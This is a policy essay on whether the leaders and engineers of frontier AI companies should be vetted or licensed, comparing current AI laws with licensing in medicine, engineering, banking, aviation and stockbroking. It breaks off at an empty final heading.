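# Vetting and licensing the people who lead AI companies

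## What it would mean to vet the people who lead AI companies

Vetting the leaders of AI companies means checking whether they are fit for a powerful post, before they take it up or while they hold it. Such checks are routine in other fields. Doctors sit examinations, bank directors in many countries need a regulator's consent, and the operators of nuclear reactors hold licences in their own names. Nobody has to pass a comparable test to run an AI company, and some people have proposed introducing one.

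Vetting would apply to the small group of people who lead frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. A developer's leaders are the people with real power over it: the chief executive, the heads of research, safety and security, the board members, and any shareholder with enough votes to control the rest. They decide which models to train, how much testing is enough and when to release them.

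Those decisions may affect people who have never dealt with the company. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is aimed at "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model might, for example, escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. The public has almost no say in choosing the people who manage such risks. Founders appoint themselves, shareholders elect boards, and boards hire and fire chief executives, as OpenAI's did when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

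Whether vetting would improve matters depends partly on evidence about whether any test can identify bad leaders in advance, and whether better ones would act differently under the same commercial pressure. It also depends on who would run the test.

### Permission for a company, a model or a person

People use "licensing" for three different arrangements. A company licence is official permission for a firm to develop or release AI systems, whoever runs it. Under model approval, a regulator examines one system and decides whether it may go on the market. A personal licence allows a named individual to do a job, and the authority that grants it can suspend or withdraw it. Aviation has all three, since an airline needs an operating certificate, each type of aircraft needs certification and each pilot needs a licence.

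In AI policy, these terms are easily confused. In a commentary on one Senate proposal, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, switched from discussing licences for "AI software" to discussing licences for firms in consecutive sentences. The difference matters because a company licence survives a change of chief executive, so a firm could pass under one leader and carry on under a much worse one. A personal licence follows the individual, so someone who loses it cannot simply move to a rival. Model approval has the advantage that the regulator can run and repeat experiments on the product, which it cannot do with a company or a future chief executive.

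The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public through a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) transcribes. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman agreed. He proposed that a new government agency should license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to revoke the licences. He suggested basing the threshold on the computing power that goes into a model or, preferably, on what the model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration carries out on drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, and conceded only that some tools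 might need a licence.

All of this concerned companies and models. Graham's comparison could have extended to people, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators as well as plants. But the personal qualifications that came up were those of the overseers. Marcus called for scientifically qualified outside reviewers. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

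Most later proposals took the same approach. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released in September 2023 would make companies register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The framework has a strict conflict-of-interest rule for individuals, but it applies to the oversight body's own staff.

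Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how licences could apply at three points. Microsoft might need one for the data centre, and OpenAI a second to train a model there and a third to release it. *Certified Safe* (2024) instead adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft types. The regulator first checks the developer's plans and security, then authorises a training run. During training, the regulator and the company draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The company may release the model only on terms that the results support. At each of these steps, the regulator examines a model or its safeguards.

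In a wider comparison, *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) broke five American proposals down into what each would govern, who would do it and how. The proposals came from OpenAI, a group of civil-society organisations, a team of 24 scholars, the California legislature and four US senators. The breakdown includes audits, shutdown capabilities, whistleblower protection and licences for developers, but no test of a developer's leaders. The closest measure to vetting, found in two of the proposals, would have providers of computing power screen their customers. The sample is small and entirely American, so it cannot prove that nobody had suggested testing leaders, but it does show how little the idea figured in prominent plans.

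Since then the proposals in Congress have moved towards approving models. The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 covers systems trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A developer that skipped the government's evaluation would pay a million dollars for each day its product ran without clearance, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). By May 2025, Altman had moved the other way and was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

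One objection to company licences also applies, less strongly, to personal ones. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), points out that every licence imposes duties and shuts other people out. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and in his experience the commercial ones came to protect their holders more than the public. A personal licence would shut out job candidates rather than competing firms, but if approved people were scarce, the companies that already employed them would benefit.

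### What a test of a person can examine

A personal test can look at four quite different things.

| Object of the test | Everyday example | A possible version for AI leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Competence: does the person know enough to do the job? | A driving test | An examination on model testing, security and emergency response |
| Past record: what has the person done? | A criminal-records check on a new teacher | A search for fraud, false statements to regulators or earlier bans |
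| Character: what lasting traits does the person have? | A psychological assessment of a police recruit | Interviews and colleagues' ratings that look for callousness or dishonesty |
| Security risk: could the person leak, steal or give way to outside pressure? | A clearance to handle state secrets | Checks on debts, foreign ties and access to the company's models |

A person can meet one of these standards and fail another. A brilliant engineer may be dishonest, or may be scrupulous but know nothing about running a company in an emergency. A clean record means a good deal in someone who has managed a large firm for twenty years, but very little in a founder of 27 who has never held power. Someone with no debts or suspicious contacts can pass a security check and still be reckless with a dangerous product.

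Record and character are the easiest pair to confuse, because examiners often infer one from the other. Documents can establish that a director lied to investors in 2019, which is a matter of record. Concluding that the director is dishonest and will lie again about something else is a prediction about character. Financial regulators often combine several of these judgements in a "fit and proper" test of whether a person is honest, competent and financially sound enough for a post. This is convenient, but a rejected candidate may not know which failing was decisive.

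### The choices any scheme has to make

The first question is whom to vet, and job titles are a poor guide. A rule limited to chief executives would be cheap to run, since it would cover perhaps a dozen people, but it would miss a research head who decides what to train or a founder who holds most of the votes but has no formal position. A rule for everyone with real influence would cover them, but somebody would have to work out who has that influence, and companies could rearrange duties to keep people off the list.

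Timing matters as much. A regulator can require its approval before a person takes a listed post, which is known as senior-manager approval. It can keep checking people's health and conduct afterwards, as reliability programmes do for those who handle dangerous materials. Or it can wait for misconduct and then disqualify the person, which means banning them from such posts. Waiting gives the regulator far better evidence, since it judges things that have happened. But the first serious failure then comes before any check, and with catastrophic risks that is the failure people most want to prevent.

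A vetting scheme must also assign the burden of proof. Suppose two former colleagues call a candidate untrustworthy, two others call her scrupulous, and nothing else is known. She is rejected if she must show that she is fit, but gets the job if the regulator must show that she is unfit. Evidence about people is often this thin, so the burden of proof may decide more cases than the wording of the standard.

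A vetting scheme also needs a penalty for failing. Graham liked the idea that an agency could put a company out of business, but that threat is hard to carry out against a firm with thousands of staff and millions of customers. A regulator might be readier to remove one person, because that does less harm to everyone else. But removal may also achieve less, because a founder who fails the test and keeps control of the shares can choose a compliant successor and go on giving instructions, unless the scheme also covers shareholders.

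### What the law requires of individuals at present

As of December 2026, the frontier AI laws of California and New York and the European Union's code of practice put their main duties on the companies that develop AI. None of them requires anyone to pass a test to lead such a company.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan has to describe "internal governance practices", but the law sets no qualifications for the people who carry them out, and the developer pays the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Leaders appear mainly in the rules on whistleblowing. These large developers must share employees' anonymous safety reports with their officers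 and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. That could make it harder for a director to plead ignorance after a disaster, but it doesn't keep unsuitable people off the board.

New York goes further towards naming people. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. If the company is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns, or has owned in the previous five years, at least five per cent of it. For a publicly traded company the threshold is fifty per cent, so a controlling founder with a smaller stake would not be listed. The company must also name three contacts to answer the authorities' questions. None of these people has to pass an examination or a background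 check, and the chief executive need not be among them. The statement goes to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which may decide what else it must contain. The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the riskiest models who sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for the models' risks at every level of the company, including the board and senior management. The chapter sets no entry test for those posts. It provides for background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to a model's unencrypted weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Those checks are meant to prevent theft and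 sabotage, and they would not cover a chief executive without such access.

China comes closest to testing individuals, though through its general law on networks and data. Companies that register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China name a person responsible for algorithm security. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to run background checks on their head of security and on staff in key posts. It also permanently bars people convicted of crimes such as hacking from key jobs in network security and operations. The Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, require a company that handles "important data" to appoint a data-security head who belongs to its management and has professional knowledge and relevant experience. These last rules apply to an AI developer only if it runs critical information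 infrastructure or handles important data. Even then, the company itself vets the security head, and the chief executive needs no qualification.

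## The case for licensing AI engineers as a profession

The most detailed plan for personal licences in AI starts with the engineers who build the systems rather than the leaders. It comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, who argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that AI engineering should become a profession like medicine. If the plan worked, engineers could restrain a reckless chief executive by refusing dangerous orders, and nobody would have to judge that person's character.

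Sharma traces most harm from AI to engineering decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the disease, some of them within four weeks. One review she cites found that none of the 62 models it examined were fit for clinical use, yet hospitals had already used such tools. She blames poor data, basic mistakes in training and testing, and the decision to sell half-finished products to desperate customers. A licence is supposed to address both the technical and the ethical failures.

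Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar suggestion in passing. He told the BBC in 2023 that people who work closely with these systems should have some kind of certification and the ethical training that computer scientists don't usually get. Sharma's article describes in much more detail how this might work.

### The parts of the scheme

Engineers would first take a degree at an accredited university. Many leading universities already teach AI programmes with much the same courses, but Sharma found that very few make safety, security or ethics compulsory. Accreditation would let the profession require these subjects.

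Graduates would then need a licence to build commercial AI products. American states usually license professions, but Sharma prefers a single federal body, like those that license pilots and reactor operators, because AI products cross state borders easily. The licensing board would first define AI engineering. Training a model would certainly count, but compiling the data or testing the result might not. Sharma would leave such questions to the board so that it could revise the definition later, much as the rules in medicine changed to let nurse practitioners do work that only doctors used to do.

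She exempts research labs and open-source communities, since a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory isn't practising medicine either. The exemption is sensible for a diagnostic tool or a customer-service chatbot, but it leaves a large gap at a frontier developer. Some of the disasters that California's law is meant to prevent could happen before a product exists, for instance if a model escaped its developer's control during training. A company could also describe much of its staff as researchers. To be useful against catastrophic risk, the licence would have to cover the training of the largest models, even if nobody planned to sell them.

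Practising engineers would write the profession's codes, which would cover technique as well as ethics. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) takes as her model the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the standard guide to mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, reviewing studies, testing drafts in the field and taking public comments. She calls the existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison. She wants engineers rather than officials to write the codes because the methods change so fast. A statute can require red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but she points out that it can't specify what good red-teaming will look like in a few years.

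Disciplinary tribunals would enforce the codes. Colleagues or members of the public could complain about an engineer, and the tribunal could impose a fine, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence. Sharma takes her rule of responsibility from the case of a hotel walkway in Kansas City that collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the structure that he wasn't managing, and argued afterwards that the engineer in charge of that part was to blame. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that whoever puts a seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. In AI, the engineer who gave final approval would be responsible for everything from the training data to the red-teaming, which would make it harder for members of a large team to blame one another.

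The last part is malpractice law. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides what counts as reasonable care, and it may conclude that a whole industry is careless. In a malpractice case, it must respect professional custom, which expert witnesses describe. An engineer who followed accepted practice, or a minority view held by responsible experts, would not be liable even if the product failed. American courts have refused to treat programmers this way, partly because programmers have no licensing system. Injured people would gain too, because a professional cannot use a contract to escape malpractice claims from third parties and would probably carry insurance. The records that the codes require might also show where the mistake happened.

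However, judging engineers by customary practice can let standards fall when companies are racing each other. If every leading developer cut its safety testing from six weeks to one, one week would become the custom, and an engineer who went along with it would have a good defence. Sharma's written codes could prevent this by setting a minimum. But the protection would depend almost entirely on how demanding the codes were, and many of the engineers who wrote them would work for the competing companies.

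### How an engineer could refuse an order

Suppose a manager tells an engineer to skip a required test so that a model can go out on Friday. At present she can object, but the manager can overrule her or give the job to a colleague. Under Sharma's scheme, skipping the test would break a binding code. If she complied, she might lose her licence, and anyone the model harmed could sue her, so she would have a selfish reason to refuse as well as a moral one. The manager couldn't easily replace her, because any substitute would also need a licence and run the same risk. The company would have reason to back down too, since it would probably pay for her malpractice insurance and could itself be liable for forcing her to break the code.

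Sharma compares this with a hospital, which cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would mean treating them badly. She extends the idea to large policy questions, arguing that if the profession decided that publishing highly capable models for anyone to download was against the public interest, Meta could not make its engineers do it.

The threat to her licence has to outweigh the threat to her job, though, and a licence doesn't stop an employer from dismissing her. Sharma answers that the licence is portable, so an engineer could leave and show it to investors or another employer. This would help her start a small company, but hardly a frontier developer, which needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Engineers who refused would therefore need protection from dismissal as well. The code would also have to be specific, because a duty to act responsibly gives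 an engineer much less support in an argument with her manager than a rule that a named test must come before release.

### Engineers or executives

One objection to Sharma's proposal is that it would license the wrong people, since engineers work within the products, budgets and deadlines that boards and chief executives choose. Sharma replies that these leaders lack the technical knowledge to tell whether their plans are feasible or wise, so they depend on engineers' advice and sign-off, as hospital administrators depend on doctors. In the Fordham University interview *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, she added that engineers know what is going on inside a company and that their interests differ somewhat from their employer's.

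Licensing engineers is a good answer where the danger comes from bad engineering. It is much weaker for decisions that only leaders make, such as whether to train a more capable model, or how much risk to accept to release one before a competitor. A company could follow the profession's code at every step and still take a terrible risk. Heads of research at frontier developers are often accomplished engineers, and the scheme might cover them if they approved technical work. But a chief executive from a business background, or a founder who controlled the company through shares, would need no licence.

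Another weakness of the comparison with doctors is that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, whose interests come first. Hadley makes this point, drawing on the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022), which reviews nine policies, including licences for developers. A doctor who refuses an order can appeal to a duty that the hospital also accepts, while an AI engineer would have to invoke the public's interests against an employer with duties to its shareholders. Legislation could create a duty to the public, as Sharma proposes, but it could not supply the professional culture that makes a doctor's refusal seem normal. Hadley also points out that investigators can rarely trace an AI failure to one person, the problem that Sharma's rule about final approval is meant to solve.

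Automation makes it harder to defend choosing engineers as the people to license. When Sharma published her first article, in December 2023, people still wrote most of the code at AI companies. AI now writes most of it at the leading labs. The rule on responsibility can still mostly apply. The engineer in Kansas City had to answer for parts that someone else managed, and an AI engineer could likewise answer for code that a model had written. But a signature is only as reliable as the checking behind it, and an engineer who has to approve far more code than she can read must either take it on trust or rely on another AI system to review it.

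Engineers would also lose bargaining power. A company that needs 500 of them is in trouble if 50 refuse to sign. If AI agents let it do the same work with 20, it only has to find 20 who are willing. But a licensing board could examine 20 people far more thoroughly than 500, and each would know how much depended on their approval. By then, though, the licence would resemble official approval for a few safety officers, who would be much closer to leaders than to the workforce Sharma had in mind.

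### A British register for practitioners and leaders

BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is Britain's professional body for computing. Around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it argued in *Living with AI and emerging technologies* that people in AI and other high-stakes technical jobs should be licensed professionals. It also said that non-technical chief executives and boards that make decisions about AI should "share in that accountability" and understand the technical and ethical issues better, but it did not say that every chief executive should hold a licence.

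BCS was bolder before the British general election of July 2024. According to Turner's *Should Unethical AI Bosses Be 'Struck Off' Like Doctors?*, the BCS manifesto called for professional registration of anyone with a significant role in IT, including leaders who use technology in critical services such as health and defence. BCS president Alastair Revell wanted the next government to make chartered status a licence to practise in areas such as AI. Applicants would have to pass an assessment of their ethical values and technical competence and renew their registration regularly, and BCS could strike them off for misconduct.

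The manifesto appeared during the public inquiry into the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software called Horizon led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran local branches. BCS promised to act against any member found to have broken its code of conduct, but Revell conceded, "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them."

BCS now runs a Register of Technology Professionals, through which it vouches for the credentials of members "who have chosen to be listed." An employer can look someone up, but an engineer who stays off the register, or is removed from it, can still work. IST, another British institute, also registers AI practitioners, so someone BCS removed could apply there. A voluntary register may help careful people prove that they are careful, but it does little about reckless people because they don't have to join.

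BCS continues to press for something stronger. In October 2025 it published a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults. The Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025) notes that 85 per cent of them agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a public register. This is evidence that the idea is popular, but not that it would prevent harm, and BCS has an interest in it because it awards professional status. BCS's *CIO network ethics professionalism and trust*, a summary of a discussion about its proposals, is more cautious. It suggests that legislation may be necessary to get practitioners to take part, and warns against making scapegoats of professionals who have made honest mistakes. If only engineers held licences, a company's leaders might be tempted to let one of them take the blame.

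### What happened when software engineers could get a licence

American software engineers have been able to get licensed since 1998, but very few have done so. Texas had long reserved the title of engineer for holders of a Professional Engineer licence, and in June 1998 its licensing board added software engineering as a speciality. Opponents warned that companies would leave the state, and in 1999 a legislator proposed a bill to halt the new licences, but it died in committee. A member of the board's advisory committee later wrote in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*, published in Communications of the ACM, that he knew of no evidence that the predicted economic damage had occurred. But a search in May 2002 found only 44 software engineers with current licences, even though Texas let people with at least 12 years' experience apply without sitting the examinations.

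Two professors at Rice University in Houston had been sceptical of licensing from the start. After four years, they wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative." No student had asked them about it, and the only change they could report was renaming their software engineering course "software construction."

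The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, had by then turned against the idea. It had worked with the IEEE Computer Society since 1993 to define software engineering as a profession, and the Texas board then asked the two societies to help with a licensing examination. In May 1999 the ACM's council declared that licensing was "premature" and would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the joint committee.

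Communications of the ACM gave two main reasons against licensing software engineers. The law offered them only the general engineering licence, which meant studying fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. People would also take a licence as an official assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and the ACM thought that nobody yet knew enough to give such an assurance.

A national examination in software engineering followed in April 2013. Twelve people sat it and six passed, according to *Licensing Professional Software Engineers*, an article in Communications of the ACM by the chairman of the committee that wrote the examination. He had once opposed licensing, and changed his mind partly after reading about the turbulent history of medical licences. He reported that 40 states now required licences for certain software engineers, and he expected others to follow. But NCEES, the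 council that runs engineering examinations for the states, counted only 81 candidates in the first five years, and only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting. It last held the examination in April 2019. Software engineers who still want a licence can take the computer-engineering examination instead, according to IEEE-USA InSight.

Few people applied for a licence, even though 40 states could require one, because the rules applied only to engineers who worked on systems that could endanger the public and who also sold their services directly to it. Many states exempted businesses that manufacture a product. The few engineers who did need a licence first had to pass a general examination of 180 questions, including some on chemistry and the strength of materials. They also typically had to work for at least four years under a licensed engineer, and there were probably few of those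 in software.

Hadley concludes from this history that licences for AI developers are unlikely to succeed. The history is certainly a bad sign for voluntary schemes such as the present BCS register. It is less relevant to Sharma's plan, which would make the licence compulsory for commercial work and base the examination on AI. The exemption for companies is a greater problem for her. The chairman of the examination committee pointed out that most American electrical and mechanical engineers have no licence and don't need one, although Sharma describes licensing as familiar from every other branch of engineering. Licences matter most in civil engineering, where individuals and small firms work directly for governments and the public. AI engineers, like most electrical engineers, work for companies that make products. Congress would therefore have to impose on AI companies a requirement that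 manufacturers in older and better-understood fields have largely avoided.

A licensing scheme could not count on much help from the engineers. According to Sharma, American doctors campaigned for licences in the nineteenth century because a wave of malpractice suits had shown how little the public trusted them. Software developers, by contrast, still generally avoid liability, and one of their main societies opposed licensing. A serious AI disaster might change their minds, but the scheme would not have been in place to help prevent it.

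### Whether there are standards to enforce

The ACM's argument that licensing was premature has returned in the debate about AI. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, has argued for treating ordinary software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, but doubts that this suits AI engineers, whose field is young and has few agreed standards. Sharma argues instead that a young field without standards is the kind that needs a profession, because the duty to write a code would force its members to agree on one. Other professions also manage with incomplete knowledge. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing how they work, and accountants had to adapt their rules to cryptocurrency as they went along.

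She adds that some bad practice is already easy to recognise, such as building predictive models without understanding basic statistics, or training a system on data with little relevance to the setting where it will be used. A code could start by forbidding the worst of these practices and become more precise later.

This reply is persuasive for everyday products but less so for catastrophic risks. Doctors can improve their standards by following what happens to large numbers of patients, but nobody can study a large number of AI catastrophes to find out which precautions work. Engineers could still agree on a minimum, such as running certain tests, recording the results and protecting the model from theft. A tribunal could then punish someone who signed a false record. But the signature could not show that a model which had passed the tests was safe. The ACM's old worry applies here, because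 politicians and the public might well take the signature as proof of safety.

Enforcement is another problem. Hadley cites an experiment in which reading the ACM's code of ethics made no difference to how students and professional developers answered 11 ethical dilemmas. Sharma wants tribunals because she would expect a code without penalties to have no effect. But she admits that America's medical boards, her main precedent, are short of staff and money and tolerate poor care. To address this, she proposes a well-funded federal board with as many outsiders as practising engineers, public disciplinary proceedings, and perhaps a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce the rules. She accepts that this system would take years to set up. The psychiatric manual she offers as an example to follow took six years, while frontier developers now release new models every few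 months.

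## The case for official approval of senior managers

Sharma's plan starts with engineers and reaches chief executives only indirectly, whereas Britain's system for banks starts with senior managers. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank normally cannot appoint a chief executive, a chair or a head of risk until a regulator has approved that person. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators punished very few senior bankers for their firms' failures. It took effect in 2016.

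A similar rule for frontier developers would let a public authority examine people before they take charge of dangerous models. It would also record who is responsible for what, so that a leader could not easily claim after a disaster that the decision was someone else's.

### How approval works in British finance

Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. They keep a list of senior posts that need approval, including chief executive, chair and head of compliance. The list also covers anyone else who runs a whole area of a large firm and reports on it to the board, so a firm gains little by inventing a new title.

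Saunders' *Will I pass the Fit and Proper test?*, a law firm's guide, explains that a firm must by law be satisfied with a candidate before it applies for approval. The firm obtains a criminal-records check and asks previous employers for "regulatory references". These go back six years and must disclose any disciplinary action for breaking the regulators' conduct rules, so a bank can't pass a troublesome executive on to another employer by leaving that out. The firm also writes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the candidate will be in charge of. The regulators require firms to assign certain duties to somebody, and larger firms must submit a map showing how all the statements fit together.

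The regulator then judges whether the candidate is fit and proper. The FCA's *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria* groups the evidence under three headings:

- Honesty, integrity and reputation. The FCA considers convictions, adverse findings in civil cases, past investigations, dismissals, and the insolvency of any business the candidate helped to manage. It also asks whether she has been truthful with regulators. A conviction does not automatically rule her out, since the FCA takes account of how serious, how old and how relevant it is.
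- Competence and capability. She needs suitable training and experience, and enough time to do the job.
- Financial soundness. Unpaid court debts and bankruptcies count against her, but modest means do not.

Almost all of this comes from the candidate's record. The FCA mostly infers honesty from what the candidate has done, and it gives no personality tests. This works well for assessing bankers, who usually reach the top after decades in regulated firms that keep files on them, but it would work much less well for the founder of an AI company.

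The law gives the regulators three months to decide an application, and the government wants to cut this to two. The FCA already decides 94.7 per cent of applications within two months, according to its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). A firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager can put someone in the job at once. Since April 2026 it has had 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the stand-in may carry on until the regulator decides.

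Approval has no expiry date, but at least once a year the firm must consider whether the FCA has grounds to withdraw it, as the law firm Farrer & Co notes. Less senior staff who could still do serious harm, such as traders, do not need a regulator's approval, but the firm must check them itself and certify every year that they remain fit and proper.

Senior managers also have a continuing duty. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the regulators can act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. A breach alone is not enough, so a manager who set up sensible controls and followed up the warnings has probably done her duty even if a trader hid losses from her. The burden of proof moves to the regulator once she has the job. It may approve her only if it is satisfied that she is fit, but to punish her later it has to prove that she failed to act reasonably.

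The government plans to loosen these rules. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove yearly certification from statute and to let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for its approval. Both changes need legislation. Large firms had complained that certification required thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A minority warned that without the regulator's objectivity, firms might make unsuitable appointments under pressure from their parent companies.

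These complaints are a good argument against copying the whole regime for AI, but they apply less to approval for the top posts, because the paperwork grows with the number of people covered and frontier developers have few leaders. A scheme that is cheap to run could still be useless if approval doesn't improve behaviour, and whether it has done so among bankers is a separate question.

### Who answers for AI at a bank

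British regulators already use the regime to assign responsibility for AI, though only inside financial firms. They consulted on creating a separate responsibility for it, but the feedback was against the idea. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) explains that they decided instead that the manager of a business area is automatically responsible for any AI people use there. The head of retail lending is therefore responsible for a system that helps decide who gets a loan, even if her job description hasn't changed.

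Some in the industry object that this is unfair to managers who do not fully understand the systems. The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to have some understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). This answer is harsh but probably right, because a bank could otherwise escape responsibility by buying a system that none of its managers understands.

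The case for official approval becomes harder to defend as AI systems do more on their own. In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of how AI might change consumer finance by 2030. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) describes the review's scale of human involvement, which runs from operating AI as a tool, through only approving its decisions, to observing while it acts continuously within limits set in advance. The review found the senior managers regime sound where AI supports a human decision. It warned that towards the observing end of the scale, regulators could struggle to identify who was really responsible, and managers could struggle to show that they had meaningful control. Even so, no respondent wanted to change the basic model of accountability, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*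 (2026).

Managers want to know what counts as reasonable steps. In January 2026 a committee of MPs asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about their AI. On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including in governance and accountability. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) predicts that closer supervision will follow. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the FCA had shed little light on what it expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). On 24 November the FCA added a statement on AI agents, which act with little human direction. It reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their obligations when they use such agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

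The head of lending needs a regulator's approval partly because of what her AI might do, but nobody at the company that trained the underlying model needs approval. The MPs also recommended that the Treasury designate major AI providers as "critical third parties", which would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight as suppliers. That designation applies to the company, and its chief executive would still not need approval.

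These difficulties would be worse at a frontier developer, where AI already does so much of the work that managers are further along the Mills Review's scale than most bankers. A head of research could truthfully say that she had not known what thousands of agents were doing overnight. A regulator would need to require in advance that she know, or at least that she have a reliable way to find out and to stop them.

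### Airline managers and American stockbrokers

Aviation authorities also check managers, and they can ask for more specific experience. In Britain and the European Union, an airline must name an accountable manager, usually its chief executive, and the people in charge of areas such as flight operations, crew training and airworthiness. The authority can reject them. American regulations require a large airline to fill five posts, which do not include the chief executive: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. A first-time director of operations must hold an airline transport pilot's certificate and have recent experience as a manager and as the captain of a large aircraft.

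Such rules work because airlines have been operating for a century and thousands of people have the required experience. Very few people have spent three years running the safety department of a frontier developer. A regulator that required this would mostly approve people who already work at a handful of companies, and it would exclude good candidates who come from nuclear safety or public health.

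In the United States, anyone who manages a stockbroking firm's securities business, including its chief executive, generally has to pass an examination and register as a "principal" with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The usual examination for general managers has 150 multiple-choice questions, mainly on the rules and how to supervise staff. Some people are automatically disqualified, such as anyone convicted of a felony within the previous ten years, although a firm can ask for an exception.

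Licensing by multiple-choice examination needs much less discretion than the British system, because an official who dislikes a candidate cannot change her mark. But the examination can only show that she knows the rules, which most people clever enough to run an AI company could learn in a few weeks. It would still be useful as a minimum requirement, since it would stop a chief executive from claiming ignorance of the company's safety duties.

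### The plans for a FINRA for AI

FINRA became a popular model for AI regulation in 2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces how this happened. In April Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who once worked at the White House budget office, proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI. In June Google published a framework with the same structure, which it called a FARO. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to be running before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA. The regulator would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

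That summer the government also intervened twice without any such system in place. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas argues that neither the companies nor the government thought this was a good way to regulate.

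Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the Hassabis plan with those of two rivals. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews of models before release, which could later become a condition of selling them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

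As Thomas and Axios describe them, these plans would test models and set standards for companies. They use the names of FINRA and the FAA but leave out the checks that both bodies make on managers. The chief executive of even a small brokerage must register with FINRA, but the published outlines of a FINRA for AI would not require the chief executive of a frontier developer to register.

### A licence for safety officers

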